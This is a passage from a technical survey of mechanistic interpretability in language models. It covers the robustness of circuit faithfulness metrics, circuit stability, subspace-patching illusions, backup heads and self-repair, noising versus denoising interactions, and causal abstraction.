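Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used resampled activations instead of means, or ablated heads at every position instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them. Depending on the combination, the score could fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, gave a median well above 100%. Using resampled activations and ablating at every position each lowered the scores.

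The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit gives 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead, the score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers mostly reflect small denominators rather than the circuit's behavior. But even the middle half of the scores spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit can behave unlike the model on many prompts when the average is good.

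The choice of replacement values can change the task, as it does for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The model chooses among three sports, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was about 33% when Miller and colleagues gave every component its mean activation, but 0% when they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those activations lead the model to a wrong answer. A circuit that transmits nothing would therefore score differently in the two tests.

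Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit. Their clearest evidence comes from one of the two compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. This transformer computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections only gives an attention head the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so ACDC did poorly with resampling. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit for the same program to match that kind of ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

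One recommendation is to choose the ablation based on what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose between names after that decision. This settles some choices but gives little guidance on others, such as whether to use a mean or a resampled activation.

### How much circuits vary with the data

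The same method can also find a different circuit when only the sample of prompts changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks (indirect objects, verb agreement and greater-than). For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples and ran the full search on every one. Each sample was the same size as the original dataset and was drawn from it at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. In further experiments, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

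They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
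| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Bootstrap samples produced more variation than new datasets, which is odd because two new samples of the same size should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the specific connections. The paraphrasing figures exclude verb agreement because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

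Part of the variation comes from the effects themselves. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For estimates from EAP, which uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Connections with large effects should therefore appear in the circuit consistently, and those near the cut-off only sometimes. The Jaccard index counts both kinds equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

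Settings made an even larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections for the greater-than task. Another version, which combined scores by their median and patched in counterfactual activations instead of mean activations, found 10 connections, only three of which were in the first circuit. For the indirect-object task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and an error of at least 0.69. Circuits that fail on most prompts are poor evidence about whether good circuits are stable, and with so few connections, a single change to the circuit changes the index substantially.

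Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report how circuits vary across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to justify their settings, test alternatives, and vary the counterfactual. In GPT-2 small, the circuits they found depended on how much noise they added to the embeddings. In the longer term, they suggest that methods could penalise connections whose effects vary, or report a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit.

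### Blocks of layers and single directions

The part of the network that researchers overwrite can be larger or smaller than a component. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. This may be because the layers compute something jointly, or it may be because restoring them together keeps corrupted information from passing through.

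At the other extreme, researchers patch a single direction within an activation. If h is the current activation, h′ the one from another prompt, and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Patching along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a v for which patching produces the intended output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the direction it finds may play no part in the model's normal computation.

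They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives:

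| What is patched | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third number, even though it doesn't change that number. The difference between the inputs shows up in the first number, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second, which activates the dormant path.

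In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so the null space of its second matrix has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes to neuron activity within this space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched MLP layer 8 for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect object task, a signal that the S-inhibition heads normally send. They measured the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the patch reversed the sign of the logit difference.

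| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction in the null space eliminates most of the effect, although that part has no effect alone. Patching all the layer's neurons even strengthens the correct answer slightly. In the residual stream, where the "disconnected" part is the one that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, the effect persists in both checks. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such patches because everything earlier layers write at that position passes through it. In the MLP layer, they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

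They found similar directions for factual recall, and showed that ROME's edits to a weight matrix closely resemble patches along one direction. Without their null-space part, these patches had almost no effect on the new answer's probability. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between tracing effects and editing success.

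### The reply to the "illusion" argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They object to the word "illusion" and argue that the directions it refers to reflect how the network represents information. Activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a component in the null space.

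Wu and colleagues use the copying network to try to show that the test for an illusion can't tell a faithful direction from a misleading one. The faithful direction is the third number, (0, 0, 1), and removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test. But they don't rescale the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires. They expect rescaling to make the failure worse, whereas it brings the output to 5, and the direction passes. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because its remainder points the same way. So the test can't tell the two apart in this network, though for a different reason than the one Wu and colleagues give.

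Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the three hidden numbers would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Their GPT-2 evidence also includes the patch of the whole MLP layer, which doesn't depend on how they split the direction.

The other objections concern the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of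 this size could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the use of a single pair of facts to learn each direction in the experiments on facts, since such a direction might just insert one answer and work for no other fact.

In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results for name order. Patching a direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP layer changed 4%. They also found that attention, not the MLP, supplies most of the name-order information in layer 8. Both groups agree that this MLP layer contributes little to the signal, but they disagree about whether a patch that moves the logit difference without changing the answer is a misleading success or a failure.

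### Activations that the model never produces

Patching can put a network into a state that no prompt produces, and the dormant paths are one case of this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Patching enough pairs will produce points outside nearly any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

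Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces. In all three, the modified activations differed from natural activations more than natural activations differed from each other.

This is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that ignores the change, its output stays the same. The change matters when it activates a path that is normally silent, as in their example of a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. An activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0:

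- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network chooses A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a B activation into an A activation, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
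| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the intended class, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal mechanism. The average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the network assigns it to B. A mean of natural activations can therefore behave unlike any of them, which is also a risk for mean ablation.

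A patch can also appear to work in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an input from the context. Normally this input must exceed 1 for the network to choose C, but after the first patch 0.75 is enough. Tests with smaller context values would miss the change. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and testing each patch in varied contexts. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. An unusual path may be acceptable if someone only claims that a direction can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

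A partial remedy is to add a penalty when learning which subspace to patch. For each patch, the penalty measures how far the patched activation differs, in distance or direction, from the average of natural activations that have the intended properties, such as a singular subject in a question. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made patched activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a small synthetic task, a version applied only to the relevant directions cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

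The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless departures, but even a small departure can activate a silent path. The penalty's target is also an average, so in the network with classes A and B, the penalty would pull patched activations towards a point that the network doesn't classify as A.

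## Backup components and interaction effects

Some components matter a lot to a behaviour but score close to zero when researchers patch them one at a time. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect object task. On 1,000 prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output on an ABC prompt, which has three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 0.29 on average, and eleven other heads had larger effects. Doing the same to head 9.6, another name mover, raised the logit difference by 0.47, as if the head hurt performance.

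But inserting head 9.9's clean output into the run on the ABC prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head in the model. Both experiments swap the same two activations of this head.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues came across a similar mismatch while trying to automate ablation studies. They used 1,209 factual prompts to measure the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and they did this in two ways. To measure the direct contribution, they applied the unembedding to the layer's output alone, which gives the amount the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. To measure the ablation effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, recomputed all later layers, and recorded how far the same logit fell.

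McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution, because later layers compensated for the loss. Without compensation, the ablation effect should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since an ablation removes what the layer adds and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. They call this compensation the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than it does in the intact model. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

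Other attention layers produce only part of this compensation. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is removed. At layer 23, this weaker suppression accounts for almost all of the response. The distinction matters because an ablation effect of zero is consistent with either mechanism. Suppose one component adds x to the output and a later one adds f. If f is always −x, the two cancel, so removing x changes nothing. If f is 0 while x is present but takes x's former value when x is removed, removing x also changes nothing, even though x supplied the entire contribution before the ablation.

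Normalisation can also produce what looks like a backup effect. Removing a large contribution usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) checked for this in the indirect object circuit by freezing the normalisation. The backup heads then stood out more clearly, so rescaling doesn't account for them.

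Nobody knows why models develop self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla shows self-repair and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks with backups.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The same problem arises in philosophical theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies philosophers' standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. Either way, the bottle would have shattered without her throw, so by this definition her throw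 did not cause it to shatter.

Backup name movers are a case of preemption, since they do little until the name movers fail. Researchers can find such backups by removing known components and looking for others that start to matter. With overdetermination, they have no known component to start from. For example, two neurons might each push a third to its maximum, so that removing either one alone has almost no effect and researchers notice neither. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, because components with the same function usually add to each other's effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a near example in GPT-2's indirect object circuit. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads both signal that a name has occurred before, and the paper found them largely interchangeable.

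Gong and colleagues prove that scores measured only in the intact model can fail to separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To see how, let a be the output of a primary component and b that of its backup, and let the model's output be

a + b − ab.

Suppose the output is a + b − ab, where a and b are the activations of two components, and removing a component sets its activation to 0. If both activations are 1, the output is 1. Removing b leaves the output at 1, and the slope with respect to b is 1 − a = 0, so ablation and gradients both give b a score of 0, the same as a component that never affects the output. The effect of b appears only when a is removed, because the output then equals b.

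A component can also score zero because its effect fades before reaching the output. Mueller's example is a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Marks and colleagues had found a learned feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activity instead of on the next-token scores. This revealed features that detect single numbers, which feed into features that detect lists of numbers and then into features that detect increasing sequences. However, including every such local influence would make most circuits too large to read.

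Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a quick search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If they do, the omissions would not be random.

### AND, OR and the two directions of patching

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement between noising and denoising with logic gates. Let two components a and b feed an output, with each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER. The table gives the effects of patching a:

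| Gate | Output | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (TIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In an AND gate, restoring a in the counterfactual run has no effect because b is still 0, while removing a from the clean run changes the output. In an OR gate, restoring a is enough to restore the output, and removing a doesn't change it because b is still 1. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. The backup in the last example is an OR gate, so denoising would have found it.

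AND gates also arise when components work in sequence. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising with activations from a prompt of random words shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head's output still leaves the wrong word in the position of "Peace".

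Most circuit searches use noising, which Chen and colleagues find leaves OR gates incomplete or missing. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to be faithful, so a search that also favors small circuits will drop the rest. A greedy search such as ACDC still keeps part of the gate, while gradient estimates taken from the clean run miss all of it. Chen and colleagues therefore run each search with both noising and denoising. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In their experiments, OR gates mostly joined backup paths with the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all needed. The two searches must be equally strict for the labels to be reliable, because a stricter threshold in one makes ADDER connections look like AND or OR.

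### Measuring the interaction

Real components rarely behave like exact gates. When a backup makes up for 70% of a loss, noising still shows the remaining 30%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the gates with a quantity that can take any value, the interaction effect from mediation analysis. Writing 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the counterfactual one, it combines four runs:

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)).

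These are, in order, the clean, denoised, noised and counterfactual runs. Denoising therefore measures the PIE alone, while noising measures PIE + INT. All components share the clean and counterfactual runs, so anyone who has already noised every component needs only one more patched run per component to get INT.

The interaction arises because later layers receive the component's output and the information that bypasses it as one sum, which they process nonlinearly. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the logit difference. Then

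INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram of states whose corners are the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ in that region).

In the AND gate, a and b each change by 1, and the mixed second derivative of ab is 1, so INT is +1, as in the table. If both had changed by 0.5, INT would be 0.25. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects add.

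Vaidyanathan and colleagues then ranked all attention heads by PIE and by TIE, using exact patching. These are the rank correlations between the two in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | Singular or plural subject | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
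| Indirect object | Three unrelated names (ABC) | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement can almost disappear, falling to 0.15 on the indirect-object task with ABC prompts in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

They attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are, which fits the bound. But the greater-than prompts differ in a single number and still give a low correlation, so how many words change doesn't reliably predict how far the activations move. The rank correlation can also be low when interactions are small, because most of the 144 heads contribute little to any one task, and a tiny interaction can reorder heads whose effects are all close to zero. The values for individual heads are therefore more informative than the correlation.

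Compiled transformers, like the two used to test ACDC, hardly show the problem. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of prompts. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. A method can therefore do well on these models without being able to handle interactions.

### Two rankings of the same heads

With ABC prompts, some of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have these average effects on the logit difference:

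| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | TIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
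| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Ranking by TIE undervalues the name movers and the backups that resemble them. The four backups that Wang and colleagues describe as most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by TIE. Wang and colleagues could still find the name movers because path patching to the final state freezes all the other heads, so those heads can't compensate.

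PIE ranks the name movers correctly but misses the heads that determine what they copy. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by TIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE. These heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The denoising experiment inserts their clean output into a run on an ABC prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, whatever signal they receive. The two groups of heads act somewhat like an AND gate, except that the name movers can raise the score of "Mary" on their own.

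Removing the interaction from the scores thus recovers some missing heads but causes the ranking to miss others. Using more similar prompts doesn't solve this either. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly agree, but the TIE ranking then misses the induction heads too.

### When several components change together

Researchers usually score components singly and then remove them in groups. Let the cost of a patch be the amount by which it lowers the logit difference. For two components A and B,

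cost of patching both = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B).

The last term, their cross-interaction, is the change in either component's TIE when the other is removed. Two redundant components have a positive cross-interaction because each has a larger effect without the other, although the INT of an OR gate is negative. A larger set adds one term for every pair, every group of three, and so on, none of which can be recovered from scores for single heads.

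In the greater-than task, MLP layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small each partly compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating layer 1 has an effect of 0.374 and ablating layer 2 has an effect of 0.517, but ablating both has an effect of 1.107. Their cross-interaction is the 0.216 by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

The interaction terms can be much larger for whole circuits. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowers performance by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads must therefore hurt performance once the circuit is ablated. They help while the circuit is intact, since ablating them then lowers performance by 1.44. Their contribution changes from +1.44 to −1.08, a cross-interaction of −2.52. The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it measures the 1.44 but cannot detect the change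 of sign.

### Backups that hardly back anything up

Cross-interactions also provide a test of whether the eight backup name movers act as backups. If a head substitutes for the name movers, its TIE should rise when they are removed. The TIE of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24), and the TIEs of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rise by 0.10 and 0.07.

For heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, the change is at most 0.02. All three resemble name movers and have a negative INT, meaning that they add less when all the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. This suggested redundancy, but a negative INT doesn't identify which component is responsible. The negative name movers are one candidate. On the clean prompt, they can attend to "Mary" and counteract the heads that promote it, while an ABC prompt contains no "Mary".

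The 2% threshold that Wang and colleagues used to select the backups may also have contributed. It applies to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much the effect grew, so a head that always makes a modest contribution could pass. Part of the repair also comes from the negative name movers. Head 10.7 normally has a TIE of −1.25, but when the name movers are knocked out it becomes slightly helpful, at +0.27. As with the late MLP layers in Chinchilla, removing a contribution also removes much of the opposition to it.

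Gong and colleagues report a more favourable result for the eight backups. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, while removing the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects. Their method, CoAx, measures how far removing each head shifts the model's output, first in the intact model and then without the name movers, and ranks heads by the increase. This ranking separates the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The AUC fell to 0.40 when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the increase is specific to removing the name movers.

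This is consistent with the near-zero cross-interactions. An AUC depends only on the order of the heads, so a head whose effect grows only slightly can still rank above most of the others. CoAx also counts any change in the output probabilities, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues count only changes in the model's preference between the two names. A head could therefore become more active without helping the model choose "Mary".

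### Holding the backups still

CoAx requires someone to supply the primary components. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to remove this requirement. They borrow an idea from the study of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's hits it, we can show that her throw broke the bottle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw.

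The fact held fixed is called a witness. In a language model, a witness is a later component that researchers pin to its value from the original run so that it can't respond to the patch. This is different from the recanting witness of path-specific effects, which is a variable that would have to take two conflicting values along different paths.

With a set of patched components M and a set of witnesses W, the TIE becomes

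Y(1, M(1), W(1)) − Y(1, M(0), W(1)).

In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers initially score higher than the name movers, at 0.74 compared with 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Choosing the witnesses is harder, because pinning a component also blocks any legitimate effect that passes through it. An induction head that acts only through the S-inhibition heads would score zero if those heads were pinned. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many combinations of patched sets and witnesses, and call the result the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). WISE can be computed from the TIE, the PIE, or a smooth minimum of the two.

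Estimating this average separately for every head would take too many runs in a large model, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable score, initially 0.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random Gumbel noise to the scores and keeping the k highest. Optionally choose some later heads as witnesses.
3. Patch each set on the same prompt pairs and measure the joint effect.
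4. Adjust the scores by gradient ascent so that sets with large effects become more likely.
5. Reduce k in stages and continue. For GPT-2 small the stages are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

The early sets are large and can contain both a component and its backup, so patching them reveals their joint effect. Smaller sets then help separate the important heads from those that were only patched alongside them. The method finally ranks heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run, after normalising the gradients and limiting extreme values, because the optimiser obscures differences in effect size.

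### What JuntaLearner gains

The evaluation covers five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, it includes a removal score, which is the share of the behaviour lost when researchers patch the circuit and let everything else respond. A specificity score subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. All three scores give small circuits more weight and cap the credit at 1. These are the averages over the 15 combinations, with heads ordered by signed score:

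| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact TIE of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates on removal. But with one setting per model, it scores almost the same as exact patching of single heads, the measure whose flaws motivated it. Its larger lead in the top row comes from choosing the best settings separately for each task and score, which favours JuntaLearner because it has settings to choose. MAttr does nearly as well on faithfulness but worse on removal, as expected, since its training patches everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

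Pinning witnesses contributes less than training on sets of heads. Training on shrinking sets improved all three scores on every model, compared with training on single heads throughout. Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. The settings chosen for the three models pin no witnesses. The evaluation may partly explain this. It lets backups respond freely, so heads score well if removing them does damage despite self-repair. Pinning the backups during training prevents them from responding, so it hides which heads these are. Witnesses could still improve a ranking meant to show which heads produce the behavior in the intact model, but these scores don't test for that.

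On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. The compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not on the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. Finding good settings also took 572 training runs across the three models.

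### Remove the interaction or report it?

The argument for removing interactions is that an explanation in terms of parts should describe what each part does on its own. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept this aim but conclude that only a search over combinations of components could guarantee it, which is infeasible for large models. The PIE is the available shortcut, but it measures a component's effect while the rest of the model processes the counterfactual prompt, which is not really the component's effect on its own. The TIE measures the effect while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, so choosing between the two measures means choosing a context.

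Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and lower it in older ones. Averaging the two groups would have hidden the most useful result. In the indirect object circuit, the size and sign of INT likewise distinguish the name movers from the heads that detect repetition.

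That separation is less useful for an unfamiliar circuit. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but for different reasons. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less helpful and the negative name movers less harmful, and only the cross-interactions distinguish the two cases. Researchers could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already established the heads' roles by other means, including group knockouts. The effects also vary between prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than its average.

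Measuring in both directions is still worth the extra run per component. If the PIE and TIE agree, the choice of direction doesn't matter for that component and those prompts, although a backup could still be dormant in both runs. If they disagree, the component is a good candidate for group knockouts. The joint TIE of the whole set is the relevant measure for disabling a behaviour, because it shows what happens when the backups are free to respond. Someone trying to explain how the intact model produces its answer has more reason to hold the backups fixed.

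## Whether measured effects single out one circuit

A circuit is a claim about how components work together, but the evidence for it is the effects of particular patches. Even if every effect is measured exactly, several circuits may fit all of them. Researchers have therefore developed tests for whole explanations, and some have counted how many different explanations pass these tests.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

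*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a set of activations, and changing the variable must have the same effects as changing those activations.

Geiger and colleagues' example takes four shapes as input, arranged in two pairs. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to the first comparison and the other four to the second.

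To test this correspondence, they use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but give some neurons the values they have on a source input. This is activation patching, except that the algorithm now predicts what the output should be. In the example below, the second group of four neurons comes from the source:

| Run | Shapes | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
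|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with four neurons from the source | – | True | True | True |

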